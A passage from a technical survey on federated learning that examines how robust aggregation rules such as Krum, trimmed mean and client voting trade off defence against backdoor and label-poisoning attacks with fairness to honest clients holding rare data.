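In another experiment, Wang and colleagues divided the Southwest planes between the attacker and ten honest clients, then counted how often the server accepted each client's update. Krum never accepted an update from any of the eleven. Multi-Krum accepted a few, but only in rounds where several of the honest clients with planes took part.

If the server picks ten of 200 clients at random, at least two of the ten honest holders appear in only about 8% of rounds. When they do, their updates are near neighbours, which improves both Krum scores. With $f = 1$, Multi-Krum also always drops exactly one of the ten updates, so it must accept at least one of any two unusual ones.

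These rejections remove the updates that could correct the attacker's labels. This does no harm if the server also rejects the attacker, and Krum did reject an attacker that simply trained on its poisoned data. But when Wang and colleagues had the attacker limit how far its update differed from the shared model, it got past every defence they tested. Krum even strengthened this attack, since it could accept the poisoned update and discard the honest ones. An honest client with rare planes has no reason to limit its update this way, so Krum may reject it more readily than an attacker that does.

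Adding random noise to the averaged model weakened the backdoor without having to judge individual clients. But as the noise increased, accuracy fell more on correctly labelled Southwest planes than on ordinary images.

### The client with 588 WOW Airlines photos

Wang and colleagues then spread CIFAR-10 evenly at random over 90 clients, all of which took part in every round. They gave one honest client, client 0, another 588 photos of rare planes, from WOW Airlines, correctly labelled "airplane". The attacker had its usual mislabelled Southwest planes and attacked for 50 rounds in a row.

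With Krum, the backdoor's success rate stayed low, but Krum also rejected client 0, and the finished model recognised WOW planes poorly. With no defence, the model did better on client 0's data but also learned the backdoor.

They measured the unfairness with an accuracy-parity ratio. If $p_i$ is the model's accuracy on client $i$'s data, then

$$\text{AP ratio} = \frac{p_{\min}}{p_{\max}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the model is equally accurate for every client, and a ratio of 0 means it gets everything wrong for at least one client. Using Krum gave a much lower ratio than using no defence.

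The ratio can understate the loss of rare knowledge. An even share of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images is about 556, so client 0 had about 556 ordinary images and 588 WOW photos. Suppose a model gets 80% of ordinary images right and every WOW photo wrong. Its accuracy on client 0's data is then about 39%, and the ratio is 0.39 / 0.80 = 0.49. This could be read as the model working half as well for client 0, although it has learned nothing about the planes that only client 0 has. The ratio is also 1 for a model that is equally bad for everyone.

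### The cost to honest clients in hospital data

Wang and colleagues built their unusual client by hand. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested aggregation rules on medical data as real hospitals had collected it, and an honest client lost out there too. One dataset has images of skin lesions from six centres. With no attacker present, Multi-Krum gave one centre, which had 1,807 training images, practically no influence on the model. Krum scored 23.2% on balanced accuracy, compared with 49.6% for a plain average. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each class, so a rare type of lesion counts as much as a common one.)

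The client that loses influence can be small or large. In a study of heart disease, the median rule, which takes the middle value for each parameter, gave a Swiss hospital with 30 training patients about half of an equal share of influence. In the skin-lesion data, the same rule did this to the largest centre, which had more than half of all the images. Both clients' updates were far from those of the other clients.

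Malkani also made each hospital the attacker in turn, and compared the result with a run in which that hospital took no part. This is the attacker-excluded baseline, and it separates the cost of losing the hospital's data from the damage done by its attack. When the largest skin-lesion centre attacked, balanced accuracy changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Rule | Loss of the centre's data | Its attack |
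|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −10.6 | −8.5 |
| Median | −7.5 | −3.8 |
| Trimmed mean | −9.1 | −2.3 |
| Multi-Krum | −13.5 | +2.0 |

With the three robust rules, most of the fall came from the missing data. Multi-Krum, which rejects one client, did slightly better with the attacker present than without it, because it then rejected the attacker instead of an honest centre.

Malkani's attackers corrupted everything they sent, so nobody knows how much of that lost accuracy a server could have recovered from their updates. The models were also linear, and deep networks may behave differently. Still, a defence can lose a lot of accuracy even when it works as intended.

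Rance and Svoboda (2023), in *Attacks on Fairness in Federated Learning*, regard filtering out deviating updates as directly opposed to fairness. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) lists consequences for a client that a server wrongly flags, including a damaged reputation, lost payments and exclusion from future projects.

Some training schemes make honest but unusual clients stand out even more. In $q$-fair federated learning, a client multiplies its update by its loss raised to the power $q$, which gives more weight to clients the model serves badly. With $q = 1$, a client whose loss is 2.0 scales its update by four times as much as one whose loss is 0.5. A server that sees only the updates can't tell this scaling from an attacker's. The defence in *FUSE* (2026) uses a small trusted set of labelled data to work out how each update arose. It rejected at most 9.7% of honest updates from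 high-loss clients, and its accuracy under the worst attack exceeded that of the best competing defence on each benchmark by 3.9 to 30.1 points.

Distance-based filters can also miss harm. According to *Fairis* (2026), an attacker can make a model unfair to one group while keeping overall accuracy and the size of its update within the normal range. Rules like Krum can't detect this because they don't measure fairness.

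### Whether harmful patterns are brittle

Li, Miao and colleagues expect malicious patterns to be brittle and to fade under honest training. "Brittle" could mean that a pattern fails on new inputs, that a tiny change to the input breaks it, or that later training erases it. A pattern can have one of these weaknesses without the others.

The plane backdoor worked on new inputs when Wang and colleagues tested it on the 49 photos they had set aside, so the model must have learned something about how Southwest planes look in general. The test isn't very demanding, since one airline's planes look much alike, but it shows that a backdoor can generalise across a natural subgroup.

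*Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) found something similar with faces. Two of its eight clients trained a hair-colour classifier to label hair as black whenever the person wore sunglasses. The backdoor worked on most of the faces in a separate test set under all five aggregation rules tried. The sunglasses were added with an image-editing model, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise the edits. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a 2025 attack on models that combine images and text, in which the trigger is a concept already present in natural photos.

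Herath and colleagues also noticed that accuracy on ordinary images was sometimes slightly lower when they excluded the malicious clients. They attribute this to losing the clean data those clients had also contributed.

Some patterns do break under tiny changes to the input, but even these can carry real information. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature $f$ as useful if it correlates with the label $y$, which is +1 or −1, and as robust if it stays useful under the worst small change $\delta$ that an adversary may make:

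$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\inf_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Bigr] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Suppose a feature points in the right direction by 0.2 on average, but an invisible change to the image can shift it by 0.5. In the worst case, the change lowers the average to −0.3, so the feature is useful but fragile.

To test whether fragile features alone are enough to train a classifier, they made small changes to CIFAR-10 images so that a standard model mistook each one for another class, then labelled each image as that class. To a person, almost all of the resulting training set looks mislabelled. Yet a new model trained on it classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly when the new labels were chosen at random, and 43.7% when all images from the same original class got the same new label. Guessing would score 10%, and normal training scored 95.3%.

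The 43.7% accuracy with fixed targets is the stronger evidence, because the visible features there point to the wrong class and should lower accuracy on the test images. Ilyas and colleagues report a finding by Gabriel Goh that a small part of the accuracy with random targets could come from traces of robust features. However, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial changes from which a model learns nothing that generalises, so some fragile patterns are useless.

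Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, dispute how useful the fragile features are. They trained networks in several ways on images that contained only fragile features, then measured how well a simple classifier could use what the networks had learned. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photos, ordinary training with labels kept 64.5% of the accuracy that natural images gave. Contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels by matching altered copies of the same image, kept only 7.4%. For robust features the figures were 88.0% and 77.5%. Li, Wang and colleagues compare fragile features to backdoor patterns, which also work only as shortcuts for a particular kind of training.

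This might suggest keeping only the features that are useful under several kinds of training. Such a test could catch some artificial triggers, but it would probably miss the plane backdoor. The attacker's images are wrong only in their labels, and a network could learn a Southwest plane's large, visible areas of colour with or without labels.

Wang and colleagues found that their backdoors lasted a long time under later training when honest clients had no examples that contradicted them. Knowledge of an exclusive class is protected in the same way, since honest clients have no images of that class. How fast a pattern fades seems to depend more on how much it overlaps with honest clients' data than on whether it is harmful.

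### Telling a backdoor from a natural feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue that no method can tell a backdoor from a natural feature without making assumptions about the data or the attack. Classical statistical methods can find planted outliers because they assume the honest data has a known shape, such as a bell curve, but nobody has a comparable description of natural images.

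One illustration of the problem is to paste hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large photo collection, and leave every label correct. A model trained on these images tends to answer "cat" when it sees a hat on something else. A real photo collection might also happen to contain many cats in hats, so an attacker can exploit this kind of association without changing the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photo can make an ordinary ImageNet model answer "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 models more likely to answer "deer". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) gives evidence that models trained on clean data contain natural counterparts to most kinds of planted backdoor.

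Khaddaj and colleagues then identify the assumptions behind existing defences and how each can fail. The last column of the table below applies these assumptions to an honest client with rare planes.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Honest client with rare planes |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples stand apart in the network's internal features | An attacker who knows this can make them blend in | Its planes may stand apart too |
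| The trigger has a certain size or shape | A hat doesn't fit the description | Little risk, but the defence also misses mislabelled planes |
| Poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean data | Some attacks use correctly labelled images, which do | Its planes may not improve accuracy on common images either |
| Common features are enough for good accuracy | Many useful features are rare | The defence treats its planes as dispensable |

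Their own defence assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They let $g_\phi(k)$ be a model's expected performance on examples with feature $\phi$ when the training set contains exactly $k$ examples with that feature. The feature's strength is the gain from one more example:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

A successful trigger has to be strong at some point, because it has no effect on the model's output when $k = 0$ and controls that output once the attacker has added enough examples.

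The defence worked well against the attacks tested. In one test, poisoning 1.5% of CIFAR-10 reduced the model's accuracy on images with the trigger to 19.9%. A new model, trained after removing the 10% of training examples that looked most suspicious, scored 85.1% on those images. Across eight tests, the defence reduced accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

But a rare class is also a strong feature. Khaddaj and colleagues themselves give the example of a rare dog breed, for which a single extra picture quickly improves accuracy. Suppose models recognise 20% of WOW planes after seeing none in training, 60% after seeing ten and 87% after seeing a hundred. The average strength is 4 percentage points per photo for the first ten photos and 0.3 for the next ninety, and a trigger could produce the same curve.

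In the test with 1.5% poison, the defence removed 5,000 images, of which at most 750 were poisoned and at least 4,250 were clean. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether rare kinds of image were over-represented among the clean ones removed. The method would also be hard to use in federated learning, because it needs access to individual training examples and Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models for each test.

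### What would make separation possible

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, turn the argument into a theorem. They allow the detector to see the whole training set and to know the distribution of clean data exactly, but it doesn't know what kind of backdoor to expect. If the number of possible examples is infinite, then for every detector there is some combination of clean data and backdoor against which it does no better than a coin toss. If there are $|\mathcal{X}|$ possible examples, a detector with error probability at most $\alpha$ needs at least this many training examples:

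$$N \ge \sqrt{L\,(\beta|\mathcal{X}| - 1) + \tfrac{1}{4}L^2} \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}L, \qquad L = \ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}$$

Here $\beta$ limits how much the clean and backdoored distributions may overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for no restriction. The detector is impractical even for tiny images. There are $2^{64}$ possible black-and-white images of 8 by 8 pixels, and with $\beta$ and $\alpha$ both at 0.1 the detector needs about 1.7 billion training examples.

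This is a worst-case result, and Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can succeed in specific settings. If the defender knows the distribution of backdoored examples, the problem becomes a standard statistical test between two known distributions. Detection is also possible if clean and backdoored examples never overlap, since the bound disappears at $\beta = 0$. They also object that almost all defences have been tested only on backdoored models, with no report of how often they raise false alarms on clean ones, which is the error that matters for an honest client with rare data.

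In this theory an example includes its label, and clean data never contains a Southwest plane labelled "truck" but occasionally contains one labelled "airplane". The condition of no overlap would therefore let a detector with the clean distribution tell the attacker's planes from the honest clients' planes, but that distribution already includes the information that Southwest planes are aeroplanes. If the server estimates it from clients whose data contains no such planes, both versions look equally unusual.

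The shared model's existing knowledge can help show which label is right. Wang and colleagues chose inputs, such as Southwest planes, that a model would normally classify correctly because they resemble other planes. The label "truck" therefore conflicts with what the model has already learned. This helps only when the rare input resembles a class the model has learned. If no other client has a seven, the model's existing knowledge gives no reason to choose the label "seven" over "one".

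Even a reliable source of correct labels might not expose every backdoor. Wang and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network ever departs from a given correct labelling is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in all cases. They also construct backdoors that occupy so little of the input space that gradient-based searches are very unlikely to find them. But a server with trusted examples of the rare group can at least test the model on those examples.

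Other clients can sometimes supply the missing evidence. In the plane experiments, correct labels from honest clients that held the planes weakened the backdoor, and Multi-Krum accepted updates from these clients when several took part in the same round. A second review of rejected updates could also draw on clients with similar data. All of this requires another client with examples of the rare group, so it can't help when only one client holds the class.

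## Flipped labels when each participant holds one class

Krum rejected honest clients with rare planes because their updates looked unusual. When every client's data is unusual, a rule that removes odd updates can reduce accuracy more than the attack does. Peng, Li and colleagues showed this for label flipping in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024; extended version in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2025). When each of ten clients held a single class and one client mislabelled its data, plain averaging gave a more accurate model than any robust rule they tried. They also proved error bounds that favour averaging in this situation.

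The attacker in that test had no correct labels, so the model could not learn the attacker's class from its updates. Averaging performed best because it kept what the model could learn from the honest clients.

### Heterogeneity and disturbance

The theory uses three quantities. The poisoned fraction $\delta$ is the share of clients with false labels, so it is 0.1 when one client in ten is poisoned. The other two are distances from $\nabla f$, the average gradient of the honest clients:

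$$\xi = \max_{k\ \text{honest}} \|\nabla f_k(x) - \nabla f(x)\|, \qquad A = \max_{k\ \text{poisoned}} \|\nabla \tilde f_k(x) - \nabla f(x)\|$$

Here $f_k$ is an honest client's loss, $\tilde f_k$ is a poisoned client's loss, and both maxima must hold for every setting $x$ of the model's parameters. Heterogeneity, $\xi$, is how far an honest client can be from the honest average, and the disturbance, $A$, is how far a poisoned client can be from that average.

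The training loss limits how much a false label can change an update. Softmax regression is a classifier that applies a single layer of weights directly to the pixels. By the softmax gradient given earlier, an image $h$ changes the weights for its labelled class in proportion to $(1 - p_c)\,h$ and those for every other class in proportion to $-p_c\,h$. If an attacker relabels a six as a three, the image and the probabilities stay the same, and only the class that gets the extra 1 changes. The relabelling therefore changes that image's gradient by exactly $\sqrt{2}\,\|h\|$, however well the model is trained. An attacker who edits the update itself has no such limit and can multiply it by a thousand.

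The proof that $A$ is bounded covers only softmax regression. For neural networks, Peng and colleagues measured $A$ during training and found that it stayed within bounds.

If the data is spread evenly, honest gradients are nearly the same and $\xi$ is small, so a client with flipped labels stands out. But when each client has one class, an honest client with only threes sends an update that favours "three" over everything else and is far from the honest average. A client with sixes labelled as threes sends an equally one-sided update that is about as far from that average, so $A$ and $\xi$ are of the same order.

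"The same order" is loose, though. Let $m$ be the length of the longest average image of any client, and assume that honest and poisoned clients have similar images. With ten classes and nine honest clients, the inequalities in the proof give $A \le 6.3m$ and $\xi \ge 0.8m$, so $A$ could be nearly eight times $\xi$, although the two were close in the experiments.

### Trimmed mean, centred clipping and FABA

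Peng and colleagues analyse three robust rules. The five updates from the Krum example, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 6.0, show how the rules work. The plain average is 2.2, and without the attacker's 6.0 it would be 1.25.

The trimmed mean treats each parameter separately. It drops the highest and lowest values, one from each end for every assumed attacker, and averages the rest. With one assumed attacker, it drops 1.0 and 6.0 and returns 1.33.

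FABA averages the updates, discards the whole update farthest from the average, and repeats until the number discarded equals the assumed number of attackers. Here it discards 6.0 and returns 1.25.

Centred clipping keeps every update. It starts from a guess at the answer and moves any update that is more than a set distance away to that distance. If the guess is 1.2 and the limit is 1, the 6.0 counts as 2.2 and the result is 1.44.

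Suppose ten honest clients each hold images of a single digit, a different one for each client, and the model starts by giving every digit a probability of 0.1. Take the weight that connects one pixel to the class "three", where the pixel has brightness 1 in threes and 0.5 in all other digits. The client with threes sends +0.9 for this weight, and the other nine send −0.05 each. The average is +0.045, so the weight rises, as it should. The trimmed mean drops the +0.9, which came from the only client with threes, along with one of the −0.05 values. It returns −0.05, so the weight falls instead.

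The result is worse if the client with sixes labels them as threes and therefore sends +0.45. The trimmed mean still drops the honest +0.9, because it is the highest value, but keeps the attacker's +0.45.

### What the error bounds say

Peng and colleagues measure error by the squared length of $\nabla f$, averaged over training. It is zero when the honest clients' average loss cannot be reduced by a small step in any direction. Long training removes part of the error, and the attack leaves the rest. When $A$ is of the same order as $\xi$, the remaining error is at most of this order:

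| Rule | Remaining error | Relative to averaging, $\delta = 0.1$ | Relative to averaging, $\delta = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | $\delta^2\xi^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | 1.56 | 25 |
| FABA | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-3\delta)^2$ | 2.04 | no guarantee |
| Centred clipping | $\delta\xi^2$ | 10 | 2.5 |

More generally, the error for plain averaging is of order $\delta^2A^2$, so unlike the bounds for the robust rules, it depends on how far the poisoned gradient can stray.

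The formulas in the last two columns leave out constants, so their values are not predictions. The full theorems give $15\delta^2A^2$ for averaging and $15\rho^2\xi^2$ for a robust rule, where $\rho$ measures how closely the rule tracks the honest average. With one poisoned client in ten, the proven values of $\rho$ give about $1.2\xi^2$ for FABA, $19\xi^2$ for the trimmed mean and $36\xi^2$ for centred clipping. The figure for averaging is $0.15\xi^2$ if $A$ equals $\xi$. On these figures, the trimmed mean is 127 times worse than averaging, not 1.56 times.

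In softmax regression with one digit per client, the same inequalities imply that no model, trained or untrained, can have an error above about $15.6\xi^2$. The guarantees for the trimmed mean and centred clipping therefore rule nothing out in this setting. If $A$ were eight times $\xi$, the bound for averaging would be over $9\xi^2$, well above FABA's.

The lower bound is more informative. Suppose nine clients have one kind of data and the tenth has another. Either the tenth client is the attacker, or it is honest and one of the nine is the attacker. A rule that doesn't know who is who receives the same ten updates in both cases and must return the same model, although the honest clients' best model differs between them. It follows that any such rule can be left with an error of at least

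$$\tfrac{1}{8}\,\delta^2 \min(A, \xi)^2$$

When $A$ is no larger than $\xi$, averaging matches this up to a constant factor of 120, and no rule can improve on averaging by more than that factor.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, prove a similar limit for attackers that can send anything, and also conclude that a server can't tell a malicious client from one with valuable but unusual data. They describe a way around the limit, which is to use a model large enough to fit every honest client's data at once. The honest gradients then all shrink to zero at the same parameters, and an attacker who keeps trying to move the model becomes easy to spot. This could help a client with a rare class, because its update would stop looking odd once the model had learned the class, but the aggregation rule would first have to let the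 model learn it.

Like the theory behind Krum, all of these results are based only on the honest clients' loss, so they don't include any benefit from learning a digit that only the attacker holds.

### One poisoned client in ten

In the main experiments, nine clients were honest and one changed every label $b$ to $9-b$, so that zeros became nines. Peng and colleagues also tried an attacker that always picks the label with the lowest probability under the current model. They split the data among clients evenly, somewhat unevenly, or with one class per client. The models were softmax regression and a small neural network on MNIST, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Besides the three rules above, they tested LFighter, a defence against label flipping that groups similar gradients and discards the smaller, denser group.

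With evenly spread data, averaging did noticeably worse on softmax regression than any other rule. With somewhat uneven data, FABA and LFighter did best on that task. Averaging did best only when each client held one class, and then it did so on all three tasks and against both attacks. In that setting, it generally remained the most accurate rule with two or three poisoned clients, though every rule became less accurate.

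In the one-class case, no rule matched the accuracy of averaging without an attack, and none could have been expected to, because the poisoned client was the only one with its digit. Even if a rule had excluded the attacker perfectly, the model would have been unable to recognise about a tenth of the test images. Peng and colleagues did not train a baseline that excluded the attacker, so their comparison does not separate the loss of that digit from damage to the other nine.

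An appendix gives exact accuracies for the small network on MNIST, using a parameter $\beta$ for how evenly the classes are spread. At 5 the clients have similar data, and at 0.01 most of a class tends to sit with one client. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| $\beta$ | Labels flipped by the attacker | Average | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
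| 5 | none | 94.41 | 93.85 | 94.10 | 94.20 | 94.29 |
| 5 | all | 94.15 | 93.82 | 94.23 | 94.37 | 93.71 |
| 0.1 | none | 94.07 | 92.51 | 94.04 | 91.70 | 91.34 |
| 0.1 | all | 83.27 | 83.05 | 94.26 | 94.49 | 80.54 |
| 0.03 | none | 94.26 | 92.99 | 86.34 | 85.17 | 85.23 |
| 0.03 | all | 83.12 | 81.52 | 74.37 | 93.96 | 75.14 |
| 0.01 | none | 94.56 | 91.64 | 86.78 | 86.81 | 80.08 |
| 0.01 | all | 85.05 | 82.78 | 77.31 | 81.62 | 72.58 |

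When the attacker flipped all its labels, averaging was best only at the most uneven setting. At 0.1 and 0.03, where the data was already very uneven, LFighter beat averaging by about 11 points. LFighter's 93.96% accuracy at 0.03 also implies that the honest clients together had enough examples of every digit, since missing one would have lowered accuracy by roughly nine points.

At 0.03, LFighter scored 93.96% with an attacker and 85.17% without one, probably because it always discards some client. It discards a blatant attacker if there is one, and otherwise an honest client whose data the model needs. Malkani's hospital experiment showed the same effect with Multi-Krum.

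At the most uneven setting, the trimmed mean was 12.5 points behind averaging when the attacker flipped every label and 14.5 points behind when it flipped none. The trimmed mean's poor result under attack therefore comes mostly from suppressing honest clients, which it does even when no one is malicious.

The runs with partial flipping bear more directly on whether a model can use an attacker's knowledge. At $\beta = 0.01$, averaging still scored 94.15% when the attacker flipped 40% of its labels, almost as much as with no attack. If the attacker held most of the examples of some digit, the model must have learned that digit partly from the 60% of the attacker's labels that were correct, much as the undefended model in the gradient purification experiment learned the digit 1 from the attacker. Accuracy fell to 85.05% when all labels were flipped, which is about the drop expected from losing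 one digit and so fits this reading. The reading remains a guess without accuracies for each digit or a run that leaves the attacker out.

Averaging was best in 21 of the 36 combinations of evenness and flipping rate, including six in which the attacker flipped no labels. Peng and colleagues report one figure for each combination and no spread between runs, so gaps of a few tenths of a point, like most of those at $\beta = 5$, may be noise.

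### Losing rare classes with no attacker

Karimireddy and colleagues had already found that robust rules can fail without an attack. They trained a digit classifier with 20 honest clients, on a version of MNIST in which each digit had a fraction as many examples as the one before. When they split the data unevenly between clients, averaging scored 98.75%, Krum 89.90%, the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all updates) 82.60%, and the median of each parameter 80.36%. With an even split, all four scored around 98%.

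The scores understate the loss, since a model that scored in the eighties had still failed to learn most of the digits. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, accuracy below 90% here corresponds to learning only the two or three most common digits. The test images must have been as imbalanced as the training images, because a model that knew only three of the ten digits would score about 30% on a balanced test.

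Larger batches of training data don't help, because the clients' updates differ due to what their data contains, not random noise. Karimireddy and colleagues give a simple example where about half the clients hold the value +1 and the other half −1. The true average is close to 0, but Krum and both kinds of median return +1 or −1.

Centred clipping scored 98.78%, as good as averaging. In Peng and colleagues' runs without flipped labels, it also lost the least accuracy of any robust rule at the two most uneven settings. Shortening an unusual update seems to preserve more rare knowledge than discarding it.

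An attacker can exploit the weakness without poisoning anything. In the mimic attack, five of 25 clients copy one honest client's update, so every update the server receives came from honest training. The copies make that client's data look typical, so the other clients' data looks unusual by comparison. On uneven data, the attack cut Krum's accuracy to 37.33%, while averaging still reached 92.73%.

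Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing as a remedy. The server randomly sorts the updates into small groups, averages each group, and applies the robust rule to the group averages, which differ less from one another than the original updates do. In the test without attackers, groups of two raised Krum to 93.27%, the median to 95.59% and the geometric median to 97.34%, but all three remained below plain averaging.

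With bucketing, one attacker can spoil a whole group, so groups of two can double the share of poisoned inputs. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that bucketing cannot guarantee more similar inputs in every round, since an unlucky draw can put similar clients together, and that an attacker can do the most harm in those rounds.

A single client with an exclusive class may gain little from bucketing. In the earlier pixel example, pairing the ten clients gives one group an average of +0.425 and the other four −0.05, so the median is still −0.05. Larger groups give the same median as long as there are at least three groups, because the client with the threes can be in only one of them.

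Uneven data remains a problem for newer defences. *ProDiGy* (2025) observes that existing rules become much less robust on such data. It scores gradients by both their closeness and their dissimilarity, and reports a usable model in settings where the leading alternatives fail.

### Attackers that do more than change labels

The case for averaging depends on the poisoned client training as instructed, which Peng and colleagues assume but a server cannot check. An attacker that can alter its update can make $A$ as large as it likes, and the bound for averaging grows with the square of $A$. The trimmed mean's bound does not change, because the rule drops extreme values first.

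A harmful update can be small. In the "A Little Is Enough" attack, malicious clients estimate the mean and spread of the honest updates, then send an update shifted slightly from the mean, always in a damaging direction. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FLToM*, compared this attack with label poisoning on CIFAR-10 data spread evenly across 30 clients, six of them malicious. When the attackers moved every label up by one class, averaging scored 50.78% and Multi-Krum 53.32%. Under "A Little Is Enough", averaging scored 35.53% and Multi-Krum 66.12%.

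Peng and colleagues recommend averaging when the data is sufficiently uneven, or when the disturbance from flipped labels is comparable to the differences between honest clients. A server following this advice would have to know in advance that attackers will only change labels. That assumption may be reasonable if, say, the attackers are ordinary users of an email service who can mark spam as harmless but can't modify the software that trains the filter. It is a poor assumption for clients that control their own computers.

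### Averaging without a server

*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a further advantage of averaging in decentralised learning. In its analysis, the remaining error of the best robust rules grows with the square of the share of attackers among a client's own neighbours, while that of averaging grows with the square of their share in the whole network. The local share can be much higher. In the six-node ring from the first section, one attacker is a sixth of the network but a third of the group that each of its neighbours averages over. Leaving constants aside, the error of the robust rules in the ring is therefore four times that of averaging.

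The bounds again assume very uneven data and attackers that change only labels. In the experiments, each of ten clients had one MNIST digit or ten of the hundred classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small photos. Averaging did best when the clients formed a line with the attacker between honest clients, and in a fan-shaped network where one attacker made up a third of some neighbourhoods. When the data in the fan was spread evenly across clients, robust rules did better than averaging.

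Rejecting a poisoned update on the line can also lose useful knowledge that came from honest clients. An attacker that follows the protocol averages its neighbours' models before training on its own false labels, so the model it passes on includes what honest clients on its other side have learned. If its neighbours reject that model, the two halves of the line can no longer learn from each other, and each loses the classes that only the other half holds. This knowledge is not a beneficial component as Li, Miao and colleagues define it, because honest clients have it, but a client at one end of the line can get it only through the attacker's update.

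## Letting participants vote on rejected updates

After a server filters out unusual updates, it can check whether any of them should be restored. In *Preventing harm to the rare in combating the malicious* (2024), Jiang, Ma and colleagues have the clients vote on this. In their tests, the shared model learned a digit that only one honest client had for training, whereas it never learned that digit with Multi-Krum. But the method depends on voters having labelled examples to test with, and in these tests every voter had examples of that digit.

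### The filter and the vote

In each round, every client sends the server its trained model. The server adds up each model's squared distances to all the others, then averages the $K$ models with the lowest totals. Jiang and colleagues use $K = 5$ with ten clients, so the server rejects half the models every round, however many attackers there are.

Krum's score counts only the nearest neighbours. For the five updates 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 6.0, Krum selects 1.1. Adding up the squared distances to all the others instead gives 1.6 the lowest total, because it is closest to the plain average of 2.2, which the 6.0 has pulled up. With $K = 3$, the filter would reject the honest 1.0 along with the 6.0.

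The server then sends the rejected models to all the clients. Each client tests each rejected model on its own test data and votes yes if the model is at least as accurate as the shared model from the same round. The server readmits a model if more than half of the clients vote yes, though in the pseudocode exactly half is enough.

Clients tested something slightly different in the method's precursor, which Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2023) described in *A Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on Long-Tailed Data*. If $B$ was the average of the $m$ models that passed the filter and $M$ was a rejected model, they compared $B$ with

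$$\frac{mB + M}{m+1}$$

This tests more directly what readmission would do, since a model that is worse than the shared one by itself can still improve the average. But a round took nearly three times as long as with Krum.

### Late votes and learned weights

To save time, the server in the 2024 version does not wait for the votes. It sends out the filtered average and starts the next round while the clients are still voting on an earlier one. When the votes for round $r'$ arrive during round $r$, the server mixes the readmitted models into the current average:

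$$M_G^r = \frac{M_B^r + \sum_q w_q M_q^{r'}}{1 + \sum_q w_q}$$

Here $M_B^r$ is the filtered average, $M_q^{r'}$ is a readmitted model and $w_q$ is its weight. If a parameter is 2.0 in the filtered average and 3.0 in a single readmitted model with a weight of 1/6, its new value is 2.14.

A readmitted model is at least one round old, so mixing it in also moves the rest of the shared model back towards an earlier state. Jiang and colleagues therefore cap the delay and start voting only at round 100 of 500, when the shared model has become fairly stable. They prove that training still brings the loss to within a constant of its minimum. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which has a single minimum, but the loss of the convolutional network in their experiments is not strongly convex.

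The weights come from a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns by trial and error which action earns the highest reward. Its inputs are the round number, how out of date the vote is, the readmitted model's accuracy and its share of yes votes. The action is a choice of weight, and the reward is the resulting change in accuracy:

$$R(w) = \mathrm{Acc}\bigl((1-w)M_G + wM\bigr) - \mathrm{Acc}(M_G)$$

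The choice of weight thus depends on test data as much as the vote does.

The weight also matters a great deal, because a high readmission rate doesn't guarantee that the model keeps the client's knowledge. With a fixed weight of 1/6, the server readmitted the honest client with the rare digit 74.5% of the time, yet the shared model still could not recognise the digit. Jiang and colleagues explain that the model took too little from that client.

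### Results with one honest holder

The 2024 experiments had seven ordinary clients, two attackers and one honest client that held a class no other client had. That class was the digit zero on MNIST and aeroplanes on CIFAR-10. The attackers relabelled all their images as "9" on MNIST or "truck" on CIFAR-10, and voted at random.

Jiang and colleagues compared their method with federated averaging, Multi-Krum and FLAME, a defence that groups updates by direction, clips them and adds noise. Their best version used a Q-network trained before the run. On MNIST, its overall accuracy was 7.98% higher than federated averaging's, 6.96% higher than Multi-Krum's and 6.78% higher than FLAME's. On CIFAR-10, the gains were 13.29%, 8.19% and 6.36%. These percentages may be relative, as they were in the 2023 paper, in which case the MNIST gain over Multi-Krum would be about 6 percentage points.

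Zeros make up 9.8% of MNIST's test images, and Multi-Krum's model could not recognise them. If accuracy on the other digits stayed the same, a gain of 6 or 7 points means the voting method's model recognised roughly 60 to 70% of zeros.

In the 2023 experiment, one client in ten had correctly labelled zeros, and an attacker had some mislabelled zeros. Voting reached an overall accuracy of 95.51%, compared with 87.29% for Multi-Krum and 87.44% for federated averaging. Its accuracy on zeros was 81.6%, which would account for about 8.0 of the 8.2 points gained over Multi-Krum.

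Jiang and colleagues also report that the server readmitted the client with rare data more than 90% of the time. This is true of only one version, under the simplest attack. The table gives the readmission rates for that client in per cent, and the range across the three versions for the attackers' models:

| Attack | Fixed weight | Q-network trained during the run | Q-network trained beforehand | Attackers' models admitted |
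|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 74.5 | 86.8 | 98.9 | 0 |
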